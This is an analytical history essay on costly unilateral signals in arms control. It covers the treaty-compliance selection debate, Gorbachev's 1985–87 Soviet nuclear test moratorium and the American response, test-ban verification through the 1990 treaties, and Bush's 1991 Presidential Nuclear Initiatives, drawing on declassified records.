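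The general form of this argument comes from a dispute about treaties. In the early 1990s several scholars, whom their critics called the managerial school, observed that states mostly comply with their agreements even when nobody punishes violations. They concluded that cooperation needs good management more than enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that the evidence was skewed by selection, because states choose which treaties to sign and avoid ones they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the treaties required little.

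They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than those of a neighbouring district that has cut none. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, so she would have to account for the difficulty of the music before using the number of mistakes to judge whether rehearsals help.

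Downs and colleagues' equivalent of musical difficulty is the depth of cooperation, which they define as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. To show why depth matters, they model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. As the agreed cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

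Much of the arms control of the Cold War was shallow on this measure. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union complete those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of weapons to rise by 50–70%. Good compliance with such terms is weak evidence of what either government would have done if a treaty had required it to give up something it valued.

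Selection should be a worse problem for a unilateral moratorium than for a treaty, because treaty negotiators face a partner who wants more from them. A government acting alone picks the activity, the date and the length of the halt, and it can pick a moment when it has nothing left to test. The Soviet Union may have done this in March 1958, when it announced a halt days after finishing a record series of tests. A government can also choose a halt to improve its image. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, quotes Eisenhower telling his advisers in May 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot", at a time when others saw Americans as warmongers.

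A hostile government would scrap an obsolete weapon as readily as a peaceful one, so even a modest suspicion that a sacrifice was of this kind does a lot of damage. Take the costly step that raised a rival's trust from 30% to 87% in Kydd's model, with 80% of security-seekers and 5% of advantage-seekers willing to take it. Suppose the rival now sees a chance *q* that the state had no use for the weapon, in which case either type would give it up. The two probabilities become:

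*security-seeker: q + 0.8(1 − q)*

*advantage-seeker: q + 0.05(1 − q)*

With *q* at 20%, these come to 84% and 24%, and the rival's trust rises only to 60%. With *q* at 50%, trust rises to 42%, and if the rival is sure the weapon was worthless, trust stays at 30%.

Downs and colleagues acknowledge that later treaties, such as START and the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, made much deeper cuts with little enforcement. They add that these cuts may be shallower than they look, because the comparison is with a Soviet political system that no longer existed. That is a fair point about the 1990s, but the selection argument needs evidence from before the decision in each case. Without such evidence, a critic can always say that a government which gave something up must have stopped wanting it.

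### Whether both objections can be true

The two complaints tend to undermine each other when they are made about the same act. If American biological weapons were worthless, the Soviet Union gained little when the United States destroyed them, and Nixon's mistake, if he made one, was to trust the treaty that followed. If their loss gave Moscow a real advantage, the United States had made a real sacrifice, and a rival that reasoned well should have taken it as some evidence of good faith. Both complaints can be true if the weapon mattered more to one side than to the other, so that a small concession brought the rival a large gain, but a sceptic has to show this for each weapon.

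If a rival exploited the first state's restraint, it would speed up its testing or production beyond the pace it had already planned, and its officials would describe the restraint as an opportunity in internal papers. A rival that kept to its old plans would count as unaffected. On present evidence, the Soviet biological weapons programme meets half of this test. It expanded sharply, but new science and domestic ambition seem to have had more to do with the expansion than any opening left by American restraint.

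The claim that a state gave up nothing by stopping has to be judged mainly from that state's own papers. The claim is stronger if the state planned to cancel the weapon before anyone thought of using the cancellation as a gesture, or had already dropped the money from its budget. It is weaker if the armed forces resisted, or if a less friendly government in a similar position kept the weapon. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons that made biological ones hard to justify, and some of its own officers said so, yet it expanded its biological programme while the United States was burning its stocks. A hostile state would evidently not always have done what Nixon did, so destroying the American stockpile was a better signal than the selection argument implies. Signing the Biological Weapons Convention was a poor signal, because the Soviet Union signed it too.

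A halt can also require a government to give up little at first but a lot later. The American test halt began after a burst of tests and at first delayed very little. A year later, it was holding up the warhead for a new missile, and by the end of 1959 Eisenhower's administration was planning to resume testing. The longer such a halt lasts, the more it should persuade a rival, but the government also has a growing reason to end it before the rival is convinced.

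## The Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985–87

Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests for about 19 months while the United States continued testing, which gave American officials ample time to interpret the halt. The idea came partly from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group run by retired officers, which had suggested a moratorium to the Reagan administration. The administration refused in a letter of 31 December 1984, and the group then wrote to Moscow. It heard nothing until April 1985, when the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought a statement to its office. Moscow was ready to stop testing on 6 August, the 40th anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, but might call off the halt if Washington did not follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

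Gorbachev raised the idea with Reagan on 10 June 1985, in a long letter that was mainly about American plans for space-based missile defences. He proposed that the two governments bring into force two unratified test treaties of the 1970s and resume talks with Britain on a complete ban. He also wanted all the nuclear powers to adopt a moratorium as soon as possible. Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan that at first glance the letter contained nothing particularly new (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*). In the letter, Gorbachev also wrote that neither side could rely on the other's "assurances of good intentions" where its security was at stake, a standard that American officials soon applied to his own assurances.

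Gorbachev announced the halt in a second letter, on 28 July, and made it public the next day. It was due to end on 1 January 1986. In mid-January he extended it by three months, as part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. In March he promised that, even after the extension expired, the Soviet Union would not test until the United States did. The United States tested on 10 April, and the next day the Soviet government declared that it was no longer bound by the moratorium.

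The Soviet Union still did not test. On 14 May, in a television address about the Chernobyl disaster, Gorbachev extended the halt until 6 August. That date passed without an announcement, and on 18 August he extended the halt again, to 1 January 1987.

By December 1986 Gorbachev's officials wanted to end the moratorium. They said so in a memorandum of 8 December, which the Wilson Center has published in translation as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). The signatories, who included the defence minister, counted 23 American tests during the halt and warned that further abstention might harm Soviet security. They proposed keeping the number of tests in 1987 roughly at the level before the halt, so that Moscow would retain the political credit it had earned. They suggested making the announcement on 11 or 18 December, because Western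 media covered world events most fully at the end of the week.

The Soviet government announced its decision on 18 December and offered to return to the moratorium whenever Washington stopped testing. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February. Unlike Khrushchev in 1961, Gorbachev had given more than two months' warning and told the United States exactly what would end the halt.

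### How Washington read it

Reagan had settled his policy on testing three years before Gorbachev's letter. In August 1982 he signed National Security Decision Directive 51, which ruled out negotiations on a complete test ban for the time being. He held that the United States needed tests to keep its deterrent credible and that a ban might favour the Soviet Union even if Moscow obeyed it. On 13 August 1985 Sven Kraemer of the National Security Council staff prepared a summary of this policy, now in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* (1985). Kraemer wrote that Soviet moratoria would hurt American forces more than Soviet forces and would leave American worries about verification unresolved. According to a covering note, few subjects in arms control had caused such bitter quarrels between government departments.

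The way Gorbachev announced the halt made officials more suspicious. His letter reached the State Department on the afternoon of 28 July, and Soviet television carried the news the next day. Two weeks later Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, used the phrase "grandstand call" in a memorandum to Reagan. Bidgood and Revill take the phrase as typical of the administration's view. Reagan initialled the memorandum, according to the source notes in the State Department's *July 1985–August 1985*. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, later explained that when Moscow expected no agreement, it usually told the public and the other government at the same time.

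Officials had less reason to feel ambushed than this suggests. On 28 July the State Department noted that a Soviet announcement around the Hiroshima anniversary had been widely expected, and it was already preparing press guidance (Reagan Library, *CHRON August 1985 (5)*, 1985). The White House also used the one day's notice to rush out the invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, as what officials called "a counter to the Soviet ploy". A spokesman announced it shortly before Gorbachev's statement. TASS, the Soviet news agency, dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

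But the invitation was more than a ploy. On 18 July, ten days before the Soviet letter arrived, Matlock (1985) mentioned in *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* that the State Department was working on the invitation. Both governments had prepared their offers in advance, and each took the other's timing as proof of insincerity.

American officials also suspected that Moscow wanted a halt to freeze the competition while it was ahead. The United States was modernising its nuclear forces, with a revived bomber, the new MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines, while the comparable Soviet programme had slowed. On 5 August Reagan said that the United States would join a permanent ban only once it had caught up, as NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reported, and a spokesman quickly added that this was not a new initiative.

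Other officials suspected that the moratorium was really aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, which critics called "star wars". Some of its most ambitious designs were powered by nuclear explosions, so their developers needed underground tests. By January 1986 the United States was well advanced on a series of tests for a laser powered by a hydrogen bomb, according to NZPA-Reuter's *‘Star wars’ in way of U.S.-Soviet deal*.

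Some of the evidence supports their suspicion. In August 1985 a press correspondent in Moscow was already describing the halt as a tactical strike in a wider Soviet campaign against the programme (Papers Past, *Geneva Summit*). Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, told him before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 that "if there are no tests, there will be no SDI". But he said this 14 months after the halt began, so it doesn't settle why Gorbachev started it. Wanting to stop missile defences is also weak evidence of hostility, because a frightened Soviet Union would have wanted to stop them as much as an aggressive one, and a joint ban would have required it to give up the same kind of weapon.

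The administration did look for ways to respond. On 14 August 1985 Reagan asked the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to study what else the United States could propose on testing. Matlock and the State Department drafted a reply suggesting that each leader name a representative for confidential talks. A covering memorandum for Reagan argued that the talks might break the stalemate over verification, and that a Soviet refusal would strengthen the American position in public. It is unclear whether Reagan sent the letter.

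On 23 December 1985 Reagan settled the question in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 203* (1985), reaffirming the 1982 policy and concluding that, as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". This reason had little to do with whether Gorbachev was sincere. Osgood and Kydd both assume that a government that comes to trust its rival will want to respond in kind, but Reagan could have fully believed the Soviet letter and still continued testing. The American refusal is therefore weak evidence that the Soviet signal was unconvincing.

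### Whether Moscow had finished its tests

The most damaging charge against the halt was that Moscow gave up nothing by it. In August 1985 Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and had no more to do. In what seems to be an earlier draft of the reply to Gorbachev, officials wrote of an "apparent acceleration" of Soviet testing. In a later draft they made the stronger claim that the Soviet Union had accelerated and completed its essential tests for 1985. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the same argument in public.

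Seismologists could detect most Soviet explosions at the time, but outsiders had no full count until 1996, when Russia's atomic energy and defence ministries published a list. The figures below come from that list and from the US Department of Energy's record of American tests.

| Year | Soviet tests | US tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 27 | 18 |
| 1985 | 10, all before the halt | 17 |
| 1986 | 0 | 14 |
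| 1987 | 23, from 26 February | 14 |

The Soviet Union held 10 nuclear tests in 1985 before 6 August, compared with about 16 if it had kept to its 1984 pace. Testing did not speed up over the year as a whole, but most of the ten tests took place in June and July, so an American analyst watching the seismographs that summer would have seen a cluster just before the announcement. Soviet test teams were probably hurrying to finish what they could before the deadline, which they had known about since at least April.

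Even so, the Soviets had not finished testing. Soviet officials recorded in 1986 that three tests were ready when the halt began and had to be postponed. A weapons programme with nothing left to test is also unlikely to have held 23 tests in ten months, as the Soviet programme did in 1987. This second piece of evidence is slightly weaker because Moscow had planned to return to its old level of testing partly for the sake of appearances. The American complaint fits the Soviet halt of March 1958 much better than the halt of 1985.

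### What the halt cost

The best evidence of the moratorium's military drawbacks comes from Soviet papers written before the Reykjavik summit. They belonged to Vitaly Katayev, the party official who later estimated the savings from Gorbachev's 1991 cuts. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* presents four of them in translation. The longest is a background paper on nuclear and space weapons that was not written to impress a foreign audience.

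They thought the halt had damaged work on new designs but not the existing arsenal. They judged that the Soviet Union could keep its strategic forces at their current effectiveness for another five to ten years by making warheads of designs it had already tested. The new designs most affected were weapons that turn part of a nuclear explosion into a directed beam of X-rays or other radiation. The beam could in theory destroy missiles and satellites thousands of kilometres away. Soviet scientists had conducted five underground tests for an X-ray laser since 1980, and the three tests that the moratorium postponed were for the same weapon. By the Soviet count, the United States had conducted ten tests for its own X-ray laser and at least five for related weapons.

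The authors therefore wrote that the halt had created a "lag". They suggested that if Washington still refused to join in January 1987, Moscow should propose a ban starting one or two years later and test on a faster schedule in the meantime to catch up. They warned that a lasting Soviet halt without an American one would give the United States military superiority in nuclear arms.

They may have overstated the danger. Officials who want to resume testing have a reason to stress what they are missing, and the authors admitted elsewhere in the paper that their information on some American space weapons might be exaggerated. Neither country ever built a working X-ray laser weapon, so the lag mattered less than they feared. But a moratorium's value as a signal depends on what the government believes it is giving up at the time, and in 1986 Soviet officials believed they were falling behind in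 a field that Reagan had made a national priority.

It is harder to establish how strongly the Soviet armed forces objected. In an August 1986 bulletin, included in the Reagan Library's *USSR* (1986), US analysts noted both Gorbachev's efforts to justify the halt at home and signs of military unease. In June Colonel-General Nikolai Chervov, the General Staff's spokesman on arms control, said on Hungarian radio that the side that stops testing "falls significantly behind". Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, called the halt a risky step in a Czechoslovak newspaper. The commentator Alexander Bovin told Soviet viewers in May that he was not very sure "our military comrades are happy about it".

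These remarks had an obvious use as propaganda, because a sacrifice impresses foreigners more if the generals seem to resent it. Chervov and Zagladin also defended the policy, as loyal officials would, including by saying that its political gains were worth having. The remarks would prove little on their own, but they carry more weight because officials expressed the same worry to each other in the secret papers.

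In two rare television addresses, in March and August 1986, Gorbachev answered letters from Soviet citizens who feared that the halt put the country at risk. In the August speech he said that the decision to continue had been hard. The next day, the party summoned the heads of the mass media and propaganda departments to the Central Committee and told them how to present the extension. The American analysts noticed that the party secretaries present dealt mainly with domestic affairs, and that the two most involved in relations with the West were apparently absent. They inferred that the decision was controversial within the leadership. The inference is reasonable, but they cited no record of a dispute in the Politburo.

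| Claimed cost | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to new weapons | Secret Soviet paper of 1986: three tests postponed, a lag to make up | Documented, though the authors had a case to argue |
| Harm to security from continuing | Memorandum of 8 December 1986, signed by the defence minister and others | Documented as their belief |
| Resentment in the armed forces | Public remarks by Chervov, Zagladin and Bovin | Partly inferred |
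| Political danger to Gorbachev | Two television addresses and the meeting of 19 August 1986 | Inferred by US analysts |

American officials had the broadcasts and speeches but not the secret papers. The analysts concluded in August 1986 that Soviet leaders thought the political benefits of the halt outweighed any military risk. In their view, Moscow was accepting the halt's disadvantages to gain influence over Western opinion. Evidence of sacrifice was therefore compatible with the theory that the moratorium was propaganda, and a larger sacrifice would not necessarily have weakened that theory.

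### Verification from the Nevada invitation to 1990

Washington publicly objected that nobody could verify a test ban. The dispute confused two technical problems. The two unratified treaties of 1974 and 1976 limited explosions to 150 kilotons, and checking that limit means measuring an explosion's size. Checking a complete halt means confirming that no explosion took place, not even a small one or one that the tester tried to muffle.

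Seismometers help with both, but they measure size indirectly. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and distant stations estimate its yield from the strength of those waves. The rock around the test site can make the same explosion look larger or smaller. American officials believed that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded 150 kilotons on occasion, and they wanted a more direct method. In a directive of October 1982 Reagan had settled on hydrodynamic measurement, which works as follows:

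- Before the test, the visiting team places instruments in the ground within a few metres of the nuclear device.
- When the device explodes, a shock wave travels outwards through the rock and reaches the instruments almost at once.
- The team calculates the yield from the speed of the shock wave, without relying on signals that have crossed hundreds of kilometres of unfamiliar geology.

In September 1984, Reagan proposed at the United Nations that the two countries exchange experts, and Moscow refused. The July 1985 invitation for a Soviet team to measure a test in Nevada was a one-sided version of the same idea. It would have helped verify the 150-kiloton limit but done almost nothing for a moratorium, since the team would have been measuring an American explosion while its own country had stopped testing. This helps explain why Moscow saw the invitation as a way to draw attention away from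 the moratorium.

Gorbachev moved towards the American position on 5 December 1985, when he wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome in the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. Time called the offer deliberately vague but reported that the administration suddenly began listening, because Soviet negotiators had refused for 25 years to let foreigners look around their most sensitive military sites. The White House nevertheless repeated its Nevada invitation in a statement of 19 December (Reagan Library, 1985). Gorbachev was offering inspections once American testing stopped, but Reagan wanted Soviet help in verifying continued tests before he would discuss limits.

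In May 1986 private scientists found a way round the deadlock. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side would set up seismic stations near the other's main test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the work for the council, and Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy, arranged it in Moscow. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, and they soon added two more stations. All three were within a few hundred kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site. Soviet scientists were to set up stations near the Nevada test site.

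The stations had no Soviet explosions to record, because the halt was still in force. They measured background noise and how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which specialists needed to know to judge how small an explosion a monitoring network could detect. Their political effect was greater, because it was harder to argue that Moscow would never accept inspection once it had let foreigners run instruments close to a secret military site with no agreement between the two governments. But when Soviet testing resumed in 1987, the authorities had the instruments switched off during the explosions.

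Official experts began to meet in Geneva in July 1986 and held six meetings over the next year. At first the Americans wanted to use them to improve verification of the old treaties, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss a test ban. After the first round a Soviet spokesman complained that the Americans would not talk about "the essence of the matter".

The two governments agreed in September 1987 to begin full negotiations by December. They would first settle how to verify the two existing treaties, so that both governments could ratify them, and then negotiate further limits. This was close to the order Washington had wanted from the start.

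Teams from each country toured the other's test site in January 1988 and then carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Each side used the hydrodynamic method at the site and compared the results with seismic readings. Negotiators drew on this experience for new verification protocols, which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, and its companion on peaceful explosions, signed in 1976, entered into force that December.

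By then the Soviet halt had been over for almost four years. Bidgood and Revill credit it with reviving discussion of test limits, which helped prepare the way for the experiment and ratification. But the American plan for on-site measurement dated from 1982, and the difference now was that Moscow accepted it. Gorbachev had asked for a ban on testing, but both countries continued to test, with better measurement.

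### Congress and the allies

The halt was better received in the US Congress. A House resolution already under discussion before the halt called on the president to resume negotiations on a complete test ban. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* complained that Gorbachev's announcement had encouraged the resolution's supporters, and called the announcement a political move to exploit the Hiroshima anniversary. A companion piece, *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the reliability of the American deterrent depended on testing and that Moscow wanted to undermine it. The House passed the resolution in February 1986 by 268 votes to 148.

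That vote did not bind the president. In August 1986 the House went further, voting 234 to 155 to cut off money for nearly all tests above one kiloton for a year, provided that the Soviet Union kept to the same limit and accepted monitoring. The stations in Kazakhstan had started work a month before, and supporters of the measure cited them as proof that monitoring was possible. In October, with Reagan about to leave for Reykjavik, House leaders dropped the measure to avoid weakening his negotiating position. In exchange, he promised to ask the Senate to approve the two old treaties.

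The halt probably did affect American policy, through Congress rather than by changing the administration's opinion of Gorbachev. A Soviet moratorium made it easier for members of Congress to vote for an American one, and the threat of losing money for tests gave Reagan a reason to revive treaties he had declined to send to the Senate since 1982. It is impossible to say how many votes the halt changed, because the resolution had support before July 1985 and the nuclear freeze movement had been pressing Congress on testing for years. Congress did not impose a test moratorium until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

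The American analysts thought Gorbachev had designed his August 1986 speech mainly for Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. He quoted messages of support from NATO countries and from the leaders of six non-nuclear or non-aligned states that had appealed for an end to testing. In their book on superpower reciprocity, Goldstein and Freeman judged that the initiative gave the Soviet Union a more peaceful image among the American public and US allies.

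Allied governments were more cautious than their publics about Gorbachev's wider programme. US envoys who consulted them on his plan to abolish nuclear weapons reported mostly negative views, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, opposed anything that would remove the American nuclear umbrella.

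### Whether persistence wore down distrust

The most favourable judgement of the halt comes from the political scientist Alan Collins. In *GRIT, Gorbachev, and the End of the Cold War* (1998), quoted by Bidgood and Revill, he argued that Moscow's willingness to persist in the face of American resistance "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion and distrust of Soviet motives". Osgood expected persistence to have this effect.

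Soviet conduct in the spring of 1986 is the best evidence for Collins's view. A government that wanted only a propaganda victory could have had one in April, when an American explosion gave Moscow an excuse to resume testing and blame Washington. Moscow announced that it was free to test but waited another ten months. A one-sided halt puts the side observing it at a greater disadvantage the longer it lasts, so Washington should have learned more from these later months than from the first five.

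But it is hard to find officials who drew that conclusion. In early 1986, half a year into the halt, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, described Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which included the first extension of the halt, as an attempt to kill the Strategic Defense Initiative. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, called the plan "largely propaganda". Shultz and Reagan took it more seriously, but Reagan's reasons had more to do with his own wish to abolish nuclear weapons. He wrote in his diary that if the plan was a publicity stunt, the Soviets would reveal that themselves. After a year of the halt, government analysts were still explaining it as an appeal to Western opinion. Goldstein and Freeman found that the halt improved the Soviet image among only a few administration officials.

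There were also other reasons for relations to improve. Reagan met the Soviet foreign minister in September 1984, and arms talks reopened in Geneva in March 1985, months before the halt. Reagan and Gorbachev got to know each other at the Geneva summit that November. Over the following two years, Moscow accepted the American proposal to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, along with verification measures that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Washington had asked for these concessions, but it had already decided that it did not want a test halt.

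Collins's claim therefore holds up better for Western publics and Congress than for the people who made American policy. The halt may have made later Soviet offers more believable without officials noting it, since a gradual change would leave few traces in memoranda. The Soviet officials who in December 1986 recommended resuming tests had good reason to look for such a change, because it would have justified 17 months without testing. They wrote that the halt was politically important and had benefited Soviet foreign policy, but they described the American position as unconstructive.

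## The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced large cuts to American nuclear weapons without waiting for a Soviet reply. He asked the Soviet Union to give up weapons that had begun to worry its own leaders, whereas Gorbachev, with his earlier test halt, had asked the United States to stop testing when it was determined to continue. Gorbachev answered Bush eight days later with cuts of similar scope. Neither government inspected the other's cuts, and the United States and Russia have since argued about whether Russia finished making them.

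### Warheads in a country that was breaking up

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup failed within 72 hours, but while it lasted Washington did not know who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. When Bush announced his initiatives, he said he did not believe the attempt had raised the risk of a nuclear attack on America, but he thought more could be done to handle and dismantle Soviet weapons safely.

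Tactical warheads were a particular worry because the Soviet armed forces kept many of them near the units that would use them. The US Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that the Soviet Union had 7,500 to 15,000 tactical warheads at 146 storage sites. Almost 60% of the sites were in Russia, and most of the others were in Ukraine and Byelorussia, which were moving towards independence. The stock included nuclear mines that one soldier could carry.

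The Soviet break-up would create several nuclear powers if each republic kept the warheads on its soil. Reginald Bartholomew, a US under secretary of state, discussed this in Moscow on 8 October with Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev. *Main Content of the Conversation* (1991), Yakovlev's record in the National Security Archive, reports that Bartholomew had just told Ukrainian and Kazakh representatives that Washington did not want new nuclear states. He also said that Bush had decided on a major initiative after the coup. Gorbachev's government also feared the emergence of new nuclear states, since it wanted to keep control of the warheads for its own reasons.

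It is less certain how far that fear explains the Soviet reply. The US analysts judged that nuclear security had become a top priority in Moscow even before Bush spoke. They pointed out that artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, which Gorbachev promised to destroy completely, made up much of the most accessible stock outside Russia. Ukrainian and Kazakh leaders resented the idea of Russia getting all the warheads, and may have found it easier to see them destroyed. Bidgood and Revill think it unclear whether such worries shaped the reply. The diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, gives their caution some support. His entry for 6 October, which the National Security Archive (1991) has published in translation, describes how he and others drafted the reply but does not mention stray warheads.

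### Three weeks in secret

The National Security Council met on 5 September, according to the National Security Archive (2016), and Bush made his broadcast 22 days later. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, remembered Bush wondering whether the United States could do something with its forces that would save money and show that it recognised the world had changed. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, citing Koch, says that a small team drew up the plan and kept the State Department out of it until the last moment.

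The team could work quickly because officials had already made the case for much of the plan. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had asked his staff how useful tactical nuclear weapons were. According to NTI, they recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete because of accurate conventional weapons. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off American ships since the mid-1980s, and the navy was also interested in removing them from surface ships.

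Most of the resistance came from civilians in the Pentagon. Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary of defence for policy, had strongly opposed the recommendation on artillery shells. Dick Cheney, who thought that forward-based weapons reassured allies, was unenthusiastic about some of the proposals. But Bush plainly meant to go ahead, and Koch recalls that refusing was not an option. Sokov and Potter report that the civilians did win one concession, by insisting that a large share of the navy's cruise-missile warheads be kept in storage.

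Allied governments learned of the plan on 27 September, the day of the broadcast. Letters from Bush reached selected heads of government and NATO's secretary-general as their offices opened, and he then telephoned the leaders of Britain, France and Germany. Bush asked for their reactions, but Koch observes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that the late notice prevented detailed consultation. Bush also called Yeltsin, with whom he had never discussed an arms control initiative.

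In Moscow the American chargé d'affaires, James Collins, briefed Gorbachev and seems to have left him a written summary. By the time Bush rang, at 9.22 a.m. in Washington, Gorbachev had consulted officials from his defence and foreign ministries. According to the American note of the call, the White House's *Telcon with Mikhail Gorbachev, President of the USSR* (1991), Gorbachev first asked Bush to confirm that he was acting unilaterally and calling on the Soviet Union to consider steps of its own, which Bush did. Gorbachev replied that much still needed clarifying, so he could answer only in principle, but that his answer was positive.

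Gorbachev offered to welcome the plan on that evening's television news. But Bush had moved his speech to 8 p.m., or 3 a.m. in Moscow, to reach more Americans, so Gorbachev agreed to respond the next day. He then asked whether Bush was calling on the other nuclear powers to join, which Bush was not. He also asked whether the initiative covered nuclear testing, and Bush said the United States was reluctant on that subject.

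In 1985 Gorbachev gave Reagan one day's notice of his halt to nuclear testing, and American officials took the short notice as a sign of propaganda. In 1991 Bush gave Gorbachev less than a day's notice of his initiative, yet Gorbachev called it historic. Bush's personal call may have helped, but rivals evidently judge an announcement by more than how much warning they get.

### The two lists

Bush divided his speech into measures he was ordering and measures he hoped Moscow would take. The table compares both with Gorbachev's announcement of 5 October. ICBMs are land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, and forces on alert are ready to launch at short notice.

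| Subject | Bush ordered | Bush invited Moscow to | Gorbachev announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroy all | Destroy all | Destroy all artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines |
| Air-defence missile warheads | None left in service | Destroy all | Move to central bases, destroy some |
| Naval tactical weapons | Remove from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many, store the rest | Do the same | Do the same, destroying some; destroy all if the United States agreed |
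| Strategic forces on alert | Stand down bombers and the ICBMs due for retirement under START | Stand down ICBMs due for retirement; keep mobile missiles in garrison | Stand down heavy bombers and 503 ICBMs; keep rail-based missiles at their bases |
| New missiles | Cancel two mobile ICBM programmes and a short-range missile for bombers | Develop no new multi-warhead ICBMs and only one single-warhead type | Cancel a small mobile ICBM and a short-range missile for bombers |
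| Strategic warheads | No new limit | Agree to abolish multi-warhead ICBMs | Cut to 5,000, below START's limit of 6,000 |

The lists match most closely on ground-launched weapons. Some of Gorbachev's offers went beyond what Bush had asked for, including a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a cut of 700,000 troops. He also proposed that both countries move the nuclear bombs and missiles of their tactical aircraft to central storage and destroy all their naval tactical nuclear weapons. Bush took up neither proposal, so the United States kept its bombs in Europe and its cruise missiles in storage.

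The two sides differed most over ICBMs with several warheads each, which Bush wanted to abolish. Many strategists thought these missiles made a crisis more dangerous because one attacking warhead could destroy several at once, giving each side a reason to fire first. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Analysis of Soviet President Gorbachev's Responses to President Bush's Initiatives* (1991), the American delegation in Moscow described the Soviet reaction as "a uniform strong negative". Soviet officials suspected Washington of seeking an advantage because the proposal did not cover submarine-launched missiles, which made up most of the American multi-warhead force.

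### How Moscow wrote its answer

Bidgood and Revill, citing Chernyaev's diary, report that many senior Soviet politicians and officers doubted that the American offer was genuine, and that others had to persuade them to respond positively. In the eight days before the Soviet reply, the doubters could have seen American bombers stand down, but hardly any tactical weapons leave their bases. The Soviet government therefore promised to match the American cuts when the United States had yet to make most of them.

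Chernyaev and two colleagues spent two days on the text while a group of ministers, generals and advisers worked out the counter-offers. The group also almost agreed to scrap the Soviet Union's nuclear bombers, which carried about 3% of its strategic nuclear weapons. One participant called the newest type, the Tu-160, a flying coffin that might reach the American coast but would probably not get home. The drafters removed the proposal after Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the defence minister and a former air force officer, objected.

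Gorbachev spoke to Yeltsin, who agreed to the statement in general terms. Gorbachev promised to send two officials to explain the details, but Chernyaev thought he then forgot. He did not inform the leaders of the other republics. The drafters were in a hurry because Bartholomew had arrived in Moscow for talks, and a later announcement might have made Gorbachev look as if he were following American orders.

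Gorbachev dealt with the same worry in the speech. The National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991) shows that Soviet diplomats quoted the speech to Bartholomew the next day. Gorbachev told viewers that Bush's initiative confirmed that "new thinking", his name for his own foreign policy, was widely accepted, and that it continued what he and Reagan had begun at Reykjavik. Presenting the American cuts as a success for Soviet ideas made it politically easier at home to match them. US analysts thought he also wanted to show that he was still a credible partner while Yeltsin and the other leaders of the Soviet republics were taking over much of his power.

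### What the cuts cost

The US nuclear stockpile fell by about half between 1990 and 1994. The steepest drop came right after the initiatives, from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992, according to the US government's declassified count. The initiatives account for only part of the decline, because the Pentagon had already planned to retire some of these weapons.

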